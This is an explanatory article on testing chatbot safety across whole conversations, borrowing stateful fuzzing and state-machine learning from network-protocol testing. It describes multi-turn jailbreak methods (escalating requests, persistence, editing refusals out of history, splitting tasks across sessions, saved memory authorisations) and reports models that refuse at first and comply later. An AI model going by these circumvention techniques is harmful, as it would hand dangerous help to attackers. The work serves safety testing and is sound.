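# Testing the safety of AI conversations as stateful systems

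## Why test whole conversations

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages using a large language model, a statistical model that generates text one fragment at a time. Companies that run chatbots train them to decline certain requests, such as helping to build a weapon, and then test whether the training worked. Many of the best-known public tests send only one message and score the reply. But in real conversations, people push back, add context, or drop a subject and return to it an hour later. A chatbot that refuses a request in its first reply may comply in its tenth.

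Engineers who test network software have dealt with a related problem for decades. A mail server's response to a message also depends on what came before, so some faults can appear only after particular sequences of messages. Engineers have methods for finding these faults. Whether those methods work on chatbots depends on how similar chatbots are to network software.

### How a chat model works over turns

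Developers set a language model's numerical parameters during training, and those parameters stay the same while people chat with it. The model stores nothing between replies, so the application supplies the memory by sending the conversation so far with each new message.

Call one user message and the model's reply to it a turn, a conversation from its first turn to its end or reset a session, and all the turns so far the history. Write uₜ for the user's message at turn t, rₜ for the reply, and c for any standing instructions from the company running the chatbot. The model then draws its reply at random from a probability distribution:

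rₜ ~ p( · | c, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₜ )

The function p is the same at turn 1 and turn 20. If the model behaves differently at turn 20, the cause is either the longer input or random sampling.

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so the programmer sends the full history with every request. The programmer can also write the earlier replies in that history by hand instead of using ones Claude produced. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". It also offers to store conversations on its own servers, but it still bills the customer for all the earlier text as input each time. Because the model receives the earlier conversation with each new message, a chatbot built on a stateless model is stateful, and the same message can get a different answer depending on what came before it.

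### Refusals and how testers count them

The standard way to make a model decline harmful requests is refusal training, in which developers reward it for complying with acceptable requests and refusing the rest. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that this is brittle because the model learns to react to the intent a prompt seems to express. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same pyrotechnic details in two ways. It fully answered the neutrally phrased request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

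OpenAI replaced this method in GPT-5 with what it calls safe-completions. In the last stage of training, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the reward is their product. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get some. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this made models safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. That doesn't establish that the models stay safe through a long session. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, argue that most safety training uses short, single-prompt examples and gives feedback on isolated replies.

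Most safety benchmarks are single-prompt benchmarks, which pair a fixed list of harmful requests with a rule for scoring the replies. The widely used HarmBench has 400 items, including direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the results of a public leaderboard that runs HarmBench alongside three similar sets of requests. On those three, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. HarmBench was harder, with an average pass rate of 67% under a strict rule that counted a reply as a pass only if two scoring models both gave it full marks. So three of the four tests barely distinguish between current models, and none of the four measures how a model behaves on the second turn.

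Since people can't read thousands of replies, testers usually hand the scoring to a judge, a language model that reads a reply and rates it for harm or compliance. Formally a judge is a function J that takes a request P and a reply R and returns 1 if the reply counts as a successful attack and 0 if it doesn't. From its verdicts testers compute an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds. With n goals and k attempts at each,

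ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ J(Pᵢ, Rᵢⱼ)

where i runs over the goals and j over the attempts.

Because that formula takes the maximum over all attempts, the success rate rises with the number of attempts. If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its success rate is 1% with one attempt and about 39% with fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Some researchers define the rate as the share of all attempts that succeed, which gives 1% in both cases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken the careless use of such figures to a medical trial that compares the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another. They also distinguish the judge from the standard of harm it stands in for, which testers generally can't consult directly.

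In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on two models and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges, which produced success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator using a written guideline put the rates at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One annotator can't settle the true rates, but a fourfold spread on the same text means that a success rate is close to uninterpretable unless the judge is named.

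### Two kinds of multi-turn failure

Conversations go wrong in at least two ways, and they call for different tests.

One way a conversation can become unsafe is that a user who wants a harmful answer gets a refusal and keeps trying, by rephrasing, supplying a justification, or approaching the goal in small steps. Salmani and Lewis measured the effect of persistence without any special tricks. They took three models whose parameters are public and had a second copy of each play a user who keeps pursuing one harmful goal, related to either specialised medical advice or weapons. A safety classifier labelled every reply. Depending on the model and the goal, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. With only two goals and one automated classifier, the experiment can show that such a decline happens but not how common it is. It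 also doesn't isolate length as the cause, because repetition, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier concessions all increase as the conversation gets longer.

The other failure can occur without an adversary, because safeguards may weaken over a long, ordinary session. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in acute distress. It wrote that ChatGPT might refer users to a crisis line the first time they say they are suicidal, but that much later in a long exchange it could give a reply its safeguards should have prevented.

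OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses a related case, where a request looks harmless by itself and becomes worrying only in light of something the user said earlier. The system fails if its reply doesn't take that history into account. After retraining, safe responses in OpenAI's tests of long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after, so it is hard to know how much of the problem remains. It also gave ChatGPT short safety notes about earlier sessions, kept for a limited time, so a reply can depend on something that isn't in the current session.

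Testing against an adversary means looking for the worst conversation a determined person could produce, while testing ordinary use requires realistic conversations and an estimate of how often they go wrong. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other, and neither can be inferred from a single-turn score. Developers report single-turn and multi-turn results separately. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn testing.

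### Simulated users: the SAGE experiment

Hiring people to hold thousands of unpleasant conversations is slow and hard on them, so researchers simulate the user. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more systematic ways to do this. A tester supplies a description of the chatbot and a written policy defining the harm to test for. A language model turns these into opening topics, called seeds. A second model then plays the user, adapting each message to the conversation so far, and a third, GPT-4o, judges the finished conversation against the policy.

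Each simulated user is high or low on each of five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism), which makes 32 combinations. Jindal and colleagues tested seven models in three applications (a general chatbot, a financial adviser and a medical adviser). They used three harm policies and 100 seeds for each pairing of application and policy, which gave 900 seeds and, across the seven models, 6,300 conversations. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the absolute rates describe an earlier generation of models.

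In SAGE, users high on all five personality traits drew at least one harmful reply in 13.33% of conversations, compared with an average of 6.69%. Users high on extraversion alone drew the fewest, apparently because they were direct and the models could recognise what they wanted. SAGE varied the personalities of users who were all trying to elicit harm, so it doesn't measure what happens to people who mean no harm.

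The main finding is that longer conversations are more likely to include a harmful reply. The share with at least one was 5.7% when the limit was five turns, 6.7% at six and 7.9% at seven. When the researchers gave the models the seeds directly as single prompts, the share was 3.39%, about half the multi-turn average.

A longer conversation contains more replies, and each is another chance to fail. If every reply carried the same independent risk, that risk would have to be about 1.2% to match the five-turn figure. The same risk would give failure rates of 6.8% at six turns and 7.9% at seven, which is almost exactly what SAGE found. The overall rise is therefore no evidence that the models became less safe as conversations went on, and Jindal and colleagues mention extra opportunities as a possible explanation. The exception is Microsoft's Phi-3 family, whose rate rose from 6.6% to 11.5%,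 where constant risk would give about 9%. The researchers noticed that these models refused early in a conversation and failed to refuse later. The decline that Salmani and Lewis report is better evidence of weakening, because they measured the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation, and extra opportunities can't lower that share.

Testers need to know whether the risk of a harmful reply is constant or depends on the conversation's history. If it is constant, asking many times is enough, but if certain histories raise it, the tester has to find those histories. The distinction may seem unimportant to someone deploying a chatbot, because a harmful reply is harmful either way.

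### Methods for software that remembers

Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it many automatically generated inputs while monitoring it for crashes and other anomalies. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues fed streams of random characters to Unix programs and crashed about 24% of them. Many later fuzzers record which parts of the program's code each input runs, and use the inputs that reach new code as starting points for further ones.

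Stateful protocol fuzzing adapts the idea to network software. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange, and a server following it moves between states as messages arrive. A fuzzer that sends one message at a time tests only the initial state. A stateful fuzzer first sends a series of valid messages that brings the server to a chosen state, then sends the malformed one. Jiang and colleagues call the opening series "prefix messages"; it is also called an "access sequence". This takes extra time because the fuzzer may have to replay the series before every test. Some tools avoid this by saving a snapshot of the server in the chosen state and restoring it.

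In model-based testing, the tester describes how the system should behave as a state model, a small set of states and the transitions between them. A program then derives test sequences from the model, for example enough to exercise every transition at least once. Coverage is the share of states or transitions that the tests have exercised. The model also specifies the correct output at each step, so it can serve as the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test has passed. Fuzzers often check only that the program does not crash.

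The usual form for a state model is a Mealy machine. It consists of a finite set of states S with a starting state s₀, finite sets of inputs I and outputs O, and two functions. For each state and input, the transition function δ: S × I → S gives the next state, and the output function λ: S × I → O gives the response. A simple login protocol needs three states and four inputs. Each cell in the table lists the output and then the next state, and "password" means the correct password for the last name given.

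| State | name | password | read file | log out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "password?" → Named | "error" → Start | "denied" → Start | "bye" → Start |
| Named | "password?" → Named | "welcome" → Logged in | "denied" → Named | "bye" → Start |
| Logged in | "password?" → Named | "error" → Logged in | the file → Logged in | "bye" → Start |

Suppose a programmer gets one cell wrong. When a logged-in user enters a new name, the server should return to the Named state and wait for the new password. The faulty server asks for the password and records the new name but stays in the Logged in state. Alice can log in, type Bob's name, ignore the password request and read Bob's file.

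No single message reveals this fault, because a fresh server responds correctly to each of the four inputs. Even the faulty step produces the correct output, "password?". The mistake becomes visible only one message later, so the shortest test that exposes it has four messages: name, password, name, read file. Only two of the 256 possible four-message sequences expose the fault (the other ends with the password instead of the file request), so random testing would need some luck to find one. A tester with the table can go through its twelve cells, sending another message after each one to check that the server is in the right state.

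A chatbot that refuses a request in its first reply and grants it in its tenth looks, from outside, rather like this server. But the server recognises only four inputs and, in a given state, always responds to each in the same way. A chatbot accepts any text, and after an identical history it may refuse on one run and comply on the next. The tester also has no table for the chatbot. Which parts of this approach still apply?

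## What the state of a conversation is

A programmer wrote down the login server's three states, but a chatbot has no such list. A tester therefore needs a definition of the chatbot's states that uses only the messages it receives and the replies it gives.

### When two histories are in the same state

In automata theory, the mathematics of machines with states, two histories lead to the same state if the system responds in the same way after either one, whatever messages the tester sends next. This relation is called the Myhill–Nerode equivalence, after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, who developed it in the 1950s.

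On the login server, logging in and out again leads to the same state as doing nothing, because every later message gets the same response either way. "Name" and "name, password" lead to different states, because "read file" gets "denied" after "name" and the file after "name, password". The server's fault is that "name, password, name" should lead to the same state as "name" alone, but "read file" gets a different response after each.

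A chatbot draws its replies at random, so the definition has to compare probabilities. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

P(r₁, …, rₖ | h, u₁, …, uₖ) = P(r₁, …, rₖ | h′, u₁, …, uₖ)

for every number of further turns k, every series of user messages u₁, …, uₖ and every series of replies r₁, …, rₖ.

Under this definition, taken literally, almost no two conversations have the same state. One possible continuation is a request to repeat the conversation word for word, and a capable model will answer it differently after histories that differ by even one word. So the exact state of a conversation is close to its full text. To get a smaller state, a tester has to choose a limited set of continuations and reduce each reply to a label such as "refuses" or "complies". Two histories then count as the same if, after each chosen continuation, the probability of each label differs between them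 by no more than some tolerance.

Because of the tolerance, two histories can both match a third without matching each other. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, and the chance that the model complies with a certain request is 10% after one history, 14% after a second and 18% after a third. The first history matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. A conversation that becomes slightly less safe with every turn can therefore end up much less safe without any clear point at which its state changed. So a small state model will describe sudden failures better than gradual ones.

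### A finite machine too large to use

A language model has a finite vocabulary, and its context window limits how much text it can read at once. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that such a model is equivalent to a finite state machine if it always gives the same output for the same input. If the model samples its replies instead, the transitions become probabilistic, but the number of possible texts is still finite. So in principle a chatbot, like the login server, is a system that moves between a finite number of states.

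The difference is size. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments and room for only 1,000 of them, a page or two of writing, could be given about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. Current models can read far more than 1,000 fragments. The theorem guarantees that a finite description exists, but it doesn't help in finding one that a tester could use.

The guarantee also depends on the model having no memory outside its context window. Viriyasuthee shows that a model with a fixed window can carry out any computation if it can read and write an unlimited store of notes. Real storage is limited, but its limits don't depend on the size of the context window.

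### Four places to look for the state

The first candidate for the state of a conversation is its full text. For a stateless model with fixed instructions, the text leaves nothing out, and anyone with the transcript has it. But two long conversations are almost never identical, so if the state is the full text, a tester can't apply what they learn about one conversation to the next.

The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the text, are another candidate. They contain no information that the text lacks, but they may put it in a more useful form, for example if one measurement tracks how close the model is to refusing. Only someone with access to the model's parameters can read them.

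A behavioural summary is much smaller and might record only whether the model has refused so far and how explicit its last answer was. State models use summaries of this kind, which testers can write by hand or learn from conversations. A summary is good enough if the rest of the history wouldn't help the tester predict the next label. The tester can check this by taking two different histories with the same summary, sending the same message many times after each, and comparing the results.

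The last candidate for a conversation's state lies outside the model, in saved memories, files that tools have changed, filters that count earlier violations, and other sessions. Starting a new chat clears the text but may leave all of this in place. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos recovered from criminals' computers. Some users had written a blanket authorisation into the assistant's persistent memory or configuration files. One fraud operator told a model to treat every target as approved in advance, and each later session started from that instruction. A tester who always begins with a clean account would miss the effect of such saved instructions.

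In the same logs, criminals divided a harmful project among several sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful. Mascellino also describes Hephaestus, an attack toolkit with more than a dozen agents in different roles, none of which had the full objective. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, treats this splitting as a separate category because the attacker combines the partial answers outside any session. Every session may be in a safe state and every reply acceptable by itself, so only someone who can link the sessions could find the problem.

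### The claim in four premises

Within a single session, the claim that multi-turn failures depend on state combines four claims that could be true or false separately:

1. If the final message stays the same and the earlier turns change, the chance of a harmful reply changes.
2. The effect depends on what the earlier turns contain and on their order, as well as on how many there are.
3. Once a conversation reaches a condition in which the model complies, it tends to stay there.
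4. A small number of conditions predicts the replies well.

The first claim is almost certain, since the model reads the whole history before each reply, so the size of the effect matters more. The second gives testers a reason to search through sequences of messages instead of just making conversations longer. If the third is true, it is useful to bring a chatbot to a chosen state and start testing from there, as a protocol fuzzer does with an access sequence. A state model requires the fourth claim, which has the least evidence behind it.

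### Changing the history and keeping the request

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a program, STAR, to study the first premise in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. STAR conducts conversations of up to seven turns. A helper model rewrites a harmful request in milder terms, creates a role to frame the conversation, and then writes each new message based on the replies so far. GPT-4o scores every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a request counts as a success if any reply scores 5. When the score falls from one turn to the next, STAR tries up to three alternatives before moving on.

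The researchers removed parts of STAR one at a time and tested each version on Llama-3-8B, a small public model, using the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. The success rate fell most, by 25.5 points, when they removed the history, so that each message arrived as if in a new conversation. It fell by 19.7 points without the retries, 17.8 without the role, 14.7 without the rule for continuing cautiously after progress, and 11.6 without the milder wording.

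Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulated history, but their results seem to support a weaker claim. They report a 94% success rate for the complete method on the same model and benchmark. If that is the right baseline, STAR still succeeded on about 68% of the requests without any history. History clearly helped, but repeated attempts with a better-framed request were enough for most goals on this model.

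A more direct test kept the final request fixed and altered the turns before it. Shuffling those turns, or cutting each one to its first 30% or 50%, substantially reduced compliance. Keeping only the last two turns produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, so extra context doesn't always make a model less safe. Inserting a refusal into the history reduced compliance at every position, most of all when it came late or replaced the first turn.

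This is good evidence for the first premise, because only the history changed. The shuffling result also supports the second, since the same material in a different order had a different effect. But a shuffled conversation is less coherent, and a final request that refers back to earlier turns may stop making sense. That still counts as a different state by the definition above, although it doesn't show that the original order had gradually weakened the model's safeguards.

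Whenever a reply scores 1 or 2, STAR replaces it in the conversation history with harmless text. The model's refusals therefore never appear in its input, where they would have made it more cautious, as the researchers' test with inserted refusals shows. A programmer can make this replacement through an interface that accepts hand-written earlier replies, but a user of an ordinary chat product can't, because the application keeps the real ones. Some of the states STAR tests therefore can't be reached in such a product, so its success rates are a poor guide to what a user there could achieve.

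Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured activations inside Llama-3-8B. They relied on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who identified a direction in a model's activation space that is linked to refusal. Suppressing this direction stopped the model from refusing. If a is the vector of activations at some layer and d is a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction, the dot product a · d measures how active refusal is. At the final layer, it was 2.35 for a direct harmful request. During a STAR conversation, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

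About 94% of the fall had already happened after one turn, which doesn't fit the researchers' description of a steady drift away from refusal. There was almost no history to accumulate by then, so the milder wording and the role are more likely causes. A low value isn't a reliable warning either. The researchers point out that harmless technical and creative conversations also have low values, and those conversations give the model nothing to refuse.

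### Escalation, persistence and order

Testing the second premise means comparing conversations of similar length but different content. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues did this by making the same harmful requests in three ways. In the direct approach, the attacker asks once. In the persistent approach, the attacker repeats the request with minor rephrasing after each refusal. In the escalating approach, the attacker starts with safe, related topics and moves to more sensitive ones turn by turn. The table gives the attack success rates.

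| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Persistent | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Escalating | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Persistence added two to six points to the direct approach, while escalation added at least 39 in conversations of about the same length. So the number of turns can't account for the difference.

It is less clear why escalation works. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues credit the deliberate organisation of the conversation. But a persistent user fills the history with refusals, while an escalating user fills it with helpful answers. In STAR's experiments, refusals in the history made further refusals more likely, so escalation may work largely because it avoids them. Either explanation supports the second premise, but a tester might need to track a different summary of the conversation depending on which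 is right.

Salmani and Lewis found a much larger effect of persistence using simulated users who kept pursuing one goal. Those users could say anything, whereas the persistent approach here allowed only minor rephrasing. Both methods are called "persistence", but the difference in their results suggests that what the user adds between refusals matters a good deal.

A second experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues varied only the questions leading up to a final harmful request. These questions came from a dataset that grades them by how malicious they are. One set of conversations arranged them from least to most malicious, another reused mild ones throughout, and a third put the different grades in random order. All three sets had the same number of turns.

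| Model | Rising | Mild, repeated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues write that the rising order did best on every model, but on three of the seven it only tied for best. On both Vicuna models, repeating mild questions worked just as well as the rising order, while random order did far worse because it put malicious questions at the wrong time. On Mistral, random order matched the rising order. Llama-3 was the only model on which the rising order beat both alternatives by a wide margin, 34 points or more.

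The pace of escalation also mattered. With four steps and the same end point, equal steps succeeded on 68% of goals with Llama-3 and 100% with Qwen2. A schedule that paused early and made its largest jump at the end succeeded on 96% with Llama-3 and only 28% with Qwen2. So the second premise holds much more for some models than for others. A sequence that causes failures in one model may cause few in another, so a tester would need a separate state model for each.

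### The objection that a conversation is only a longer prompt

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still see no need to talk about state. The model receives one block of text and produces a reply, so a multi-turn attack may just be a long prompt split across several messages.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this view in *One-Shot is Enough*. They took 537 conversations in which people had gotten harmful replies from a model, removed the model's replies, and combined each conversation's user messages into a single message, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside code. They then compared these single messages with the original conversations on four models.

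On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time, and the three single-message formats succeeded 81.4%, 68.2% and 85.8% of the time. The researchers' headline gain of 17.5 points comes from taking the best of the three formats for each conversation, which gives the single message three attempts and the conversation only one. Individually, all three formats beat the conversations on Mistral-7B and did worse by four to eight points on Llama-3-70B. On GPT-4o-mini, one format matched the conversations and two did worse, and the share of replies with the maximum harm score fell from 32% to between 16% and 23%.

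So the model's own replies are often unnecessary, and a single message can have much the same effect as a whole conversation. Some tactics did need real turns, such as telling the model to continue from its refusal. The flattened messages also don't show that an attacker could have done without the conversation, because people wrote the original 537 series of messages while reading a model's replies and adjusting to them. Ha and colleagues compressed attacks that had already been found this way, which is easier than finding them.

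The objection is also a weaker argument against state than it looks. The login server's state depends entirely on the messages it has received, so one could also call a login session a long prompt. Testers speak of state because many different series of messages lead to the same later behaviour, and treating them together saves work. If a conversation and a flattened message leave a model equally likely to comply, they put it in the same state for the tester's purposes.

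The route still matters for any filter that checks messages. Ha and colleagues tested both versions with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It classified 66% of the original conversations as safe, compared with 57–59% of the flattened messages. A tester who used only single messages would misjudge how well this filter works on conversations.

### Whether failure persists

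The third premise predicts that once an attack has worked, the next harmful request will succeed more easily. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 models from 2023 and 2024. It used four automated attack methods to get a harmful first reply, then asked follow-up questions without any attack.

When the follow-up concerned the same subject, models gave a harmful answer 53–65% of the time on average, depending on the attack method. Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 10–18% of these questions and Koala-7B to at least 80%. Many of the follow-ups ask for more detail about the first answer, so this shows that a model that has already failed tends to keep failing on the same subject, not that it has become less safe in general.

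The researchers tested that by switching to an unrelated harmful question, which succeeded 20–29% of the time on average. There is no clean baseline for these rates, because some of the models would have answered many such questions without an earlier attack. In about 10% of cases, the unrelated question succeeded even though the first attack had failed. If that 10% is a share of all follow-ups, between a third and a half of the successes followed a failed attack.

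Conversations of up to five turns give better evidence, though only for two versions of Llama 2. These models answered fewer than 4% of the unrelated questions in the second turn, but once they had answered one, they answered 67–80% of the questions in turns three to five. Only about a hundred conversations with each model got that far, so they are a small and selected group. Still, this is roughly what a tester means by a state, because a few histories led to a condition in which the model kept complying, and one answer to an unrelated question was enough to identify those histories.

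### Gradual or abrupt change

In STAR's measurements, the change looks abrupt, with most of it in one turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that names introduced with the role coincided with sharp peaks in how strongly the model's activations predicted compliance. They describe the change as a phase transition, like water freezing. The role and the new wording arrive together in the first message, so a sudden change there is unsurprising. These results don't show how a conversation changes when no message differs so much from the one before it.

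Two physicists at George Washington University have proposed a formula for the moment of change. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, represent the conversation so far by a vector C, the average of the model's activations over the text. They compute similar averages for a few sample sentences of acceptable content (B) and unacceptable content (D). The quantity that matters is

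x = C · (D − B)

If x is positive, the conversation is closer to the unacceptable samples, and the model immediately produces unacceptable content. If x is negative, the model starts with acceptable content, which then becomes part of its input.

What happens next depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier text. The weight grows exponentially with the dot product between vectors. In the simplest case, which *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) works through, the original conversation has weight w = 1 / (1 + n·e^(B·(B − C))) after n acceptable sentences, and those sentences share the rest. The combined state is wC + (1 − w)B. The output tips when the dot product of that state with D − B reaches zero, which happens at

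n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × e^(B·(C − B))

A delayed change requires B · D to be larger than B · B, which can happen if D is a longer vector pointing in a similar direction to B. Each acceptable sentence then moves the state a little towards the unacceptable side. If B · B is larger, the output never tips. For example, if C · (D − B) is −0.5, B · (B − D) is −0.1 and B · (C − B) is −0.2, then n* is about 4.1, and the model writes five acceptable sentences before an unacceptable one.

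In this model, the internal state shifts slightly with every sentence, and the output changes abruptly when the state crosses a boundary. A tester who looks only at refusals and answers would see no change for several turns and then a sudden failure. Random sampling would make the change less abrupt, because near the boundary the language model would sometimes comply and sometimes refuse.

The evidence for the formula is limited. Johnson and Huo tested it with three prompts on seven public models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted whether unacceptable content would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. The formula only had to choose between those two categories, within a single reply from a model without refusal training, so the result doesn't show that it can predict the turn at which a modern chatbot will fail. Their earlier paper, *Jekyll-and-Hyde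 Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), treats the tipping point as fixed from the moment a reply begins. In a conversation, each new user message changes C, so a tester would have to recalculate the tipping point every turn.

Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 real chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations, which Stanford researchers had collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of an undesirable reply rose with the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation (an odds ratio of 4.7), and were also higher when the user message immediately before the reply was undesirable (2.7). Conversation length had no detectable effect. Undesirable replies clustered more than chance would predict, though the correlation between neighbouring replies was only 0.09.

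These results come from labels on the messages, so they don't test the formula's vectors. Johnson and Huo argue that the order of the effects rules out rival explanations, such as fatigue from length or the influence of the latest message alone. But the sizes of odds ratios aren't directly comparable when one predictor is a proportion and another is a yes-or-no fact. With 19 users, the earlier share of undesirable content may also reflect what each person usually talked about.

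The regression is still useful for designing a behavioural summary. The latest message alone left out information that helped to predict the next reply, so a state model that includes only one turn would probably be too small. A running share of undesirable content is easy to compute from a transcript and would be a sensible first addition, but a count of turns would have added nothing in these conversations.

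## Inferring a state model from conversations

A tester who has no list of a chatbot's states can try to build one from its behaviour. In active learning, a program chooses which messages to send and builds a state model from the replies. In passive learning, the program builds the model from recorded conversations. Engineers have used both methods on network software for years, and chatbot testers can learn from their successes and mistakes.

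### Learning by asking

The standard method of active learning is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner resets the system, sends a sequence of messages and records the output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete state model and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, which is a sequence of messages for which the model and the system give different outputs.

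The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for an access sequence, each column for a continuation to send after it, and each cell holds the resulting output. If two rows have the same entries, the learner treats them as one state until a later output distinguishes them. This approximates Myhill–Nerode equivalence by comparing a short list of continuations instead of all possible ones.

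For the login server, the learner starts with the empty sequence as its only row and the four inputs as columns. It then tries each input as an access sequence. "Password", "read file" and "log out" each produce the same row as sending nothing, so they leave the server in its starting state. "Name" produces a new row, and therefore a new state. The learner extends "name" by each of the four inputs and finds one more new row, after "name, password". Extending that sequence turns up only rows it has already seen, so every message from a known state now leads to a known state. These are the three distinct rows:

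| Sent so far | name | password | read file | log out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | "password?" | "error" | "denied" | "bye" |
| name | "password?" | "welcome" | "denied" | "bye" |
| name, password | "password?" | "error" | the file | "bye" |

The whole process takes 52 queries (13 access sequences with four continuations each). One of them is "name, password, name, read file", the test that exposes the programmer's mistake. On the faulty server, the row for "name, password, name" matches the Logged in state instead of the Named state, so the learned model contains the wrong transition. L* cannot detect this error, so someone still has to compare the model with what the server should do.

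Equivalence queries find behaviour that the table misses. Suppose the server locked everyone out after three log-outs. None of the 52 queries contains three log-outs, so the learner would still produce the same three-state model. A counterexample such as "log out, log out, log out, name" would show that this model is wrong. The learner then adds the endings of the counterexample as new columns and fills in the larger table. At least one of the new columns separates two rows that used to match.

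Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a system with n states needs at most n − 1 corrections. With k inputs and a longest counterexample of m messages, the number of membership queries in L* grows in proportion to kmn² at worst. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, used a newer algorithm, TTT, whose query count grows as kn² + n log m. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the work, and doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it.

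In practice nobody can answer an equivalence query, because that would require already knowing the right model. Testers instead send many extra sequences and accept the guessed model if none of them contradicts it.

### What active learning found in TLS

In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll ran a modified version of L* on nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. For servers, the learner chose from eight abstract messages, such as an opening greeting, a signal to start encrypting, and ordinary data. A mapper turned each message into a real packet and each response back into a label. The mapper had to do the cryptography and remember the keys, because a server returns an error if a message is encrypted with the wrong ones. It also needed labels for silence, for a response it couldn't decrypt, and for a closed connection.

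To check each guess, de Ruiter and Poll used the W-method, which generates a set of sequences guaranteed to expose any error as long as the real machine has no more than a chosen number of undiscovered states, which they set at two. The learned server models had between 6 and 16 states and took from six minutes to more than eight hours to produce. For every server, checking the guesses took more queries (517–26,353) than building them (350–1,370).

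The models revealed new security flaws in three of the nine implementations:

- In GnuTLS, the model contained a second copy of part of the opening handshake. A heartbeat, a message meant only to keep a connection alive, moved the server into this copy by wiping its record of the earlier messages. The two sides compare those records to detect tampering.
- Java's implementation had an extra route to exchanging data on which the client never turned on encryption. The server accepted the client's unencrypted data anyway.
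- In OpenSSL, an additional encryption signal after the handshake made the server use the same keys in both directions.

The developers fixed all three. The GnuTLS model shrank from 12 states to 7.

De Ruiter and Poll found these flaws by looking at the diagrams and treating every superfluous state as suspicious. That is reasonable for a security protocol, where the simplest correct server needed only six states, but not for a chatbot, which may have an extra state because the user changed the subject.

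Some of the oddities also came from the mapper. In one OpenSSL model, sending two greetings led to a dead end only because the mapper and the server included different messages in the final check. OpenSSL also saved heartbeats it received during the handshake and answered them afterwards. Each additional heartbeat therefore created a new state, and the researchers had to exclude heartbeats to get a finite model. A chat history accumulates in the same way, so a tester will get a small model of a chatbot only if the labels leave out most of that history.

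One of their shortcuts is unlikely to help with chatbots. Once a server closed the connection, the learner stopped extending that sequence, since nothing more could happen. In a comparison on GnuTLS, this cut the checking sequences from 68,578 to 4,126. The implementation that needed the most checks, 26,353, left its connections open. A chatbot generally keeps responding after it refuses, so most sequences remain worth extending.

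### A response code is not a state

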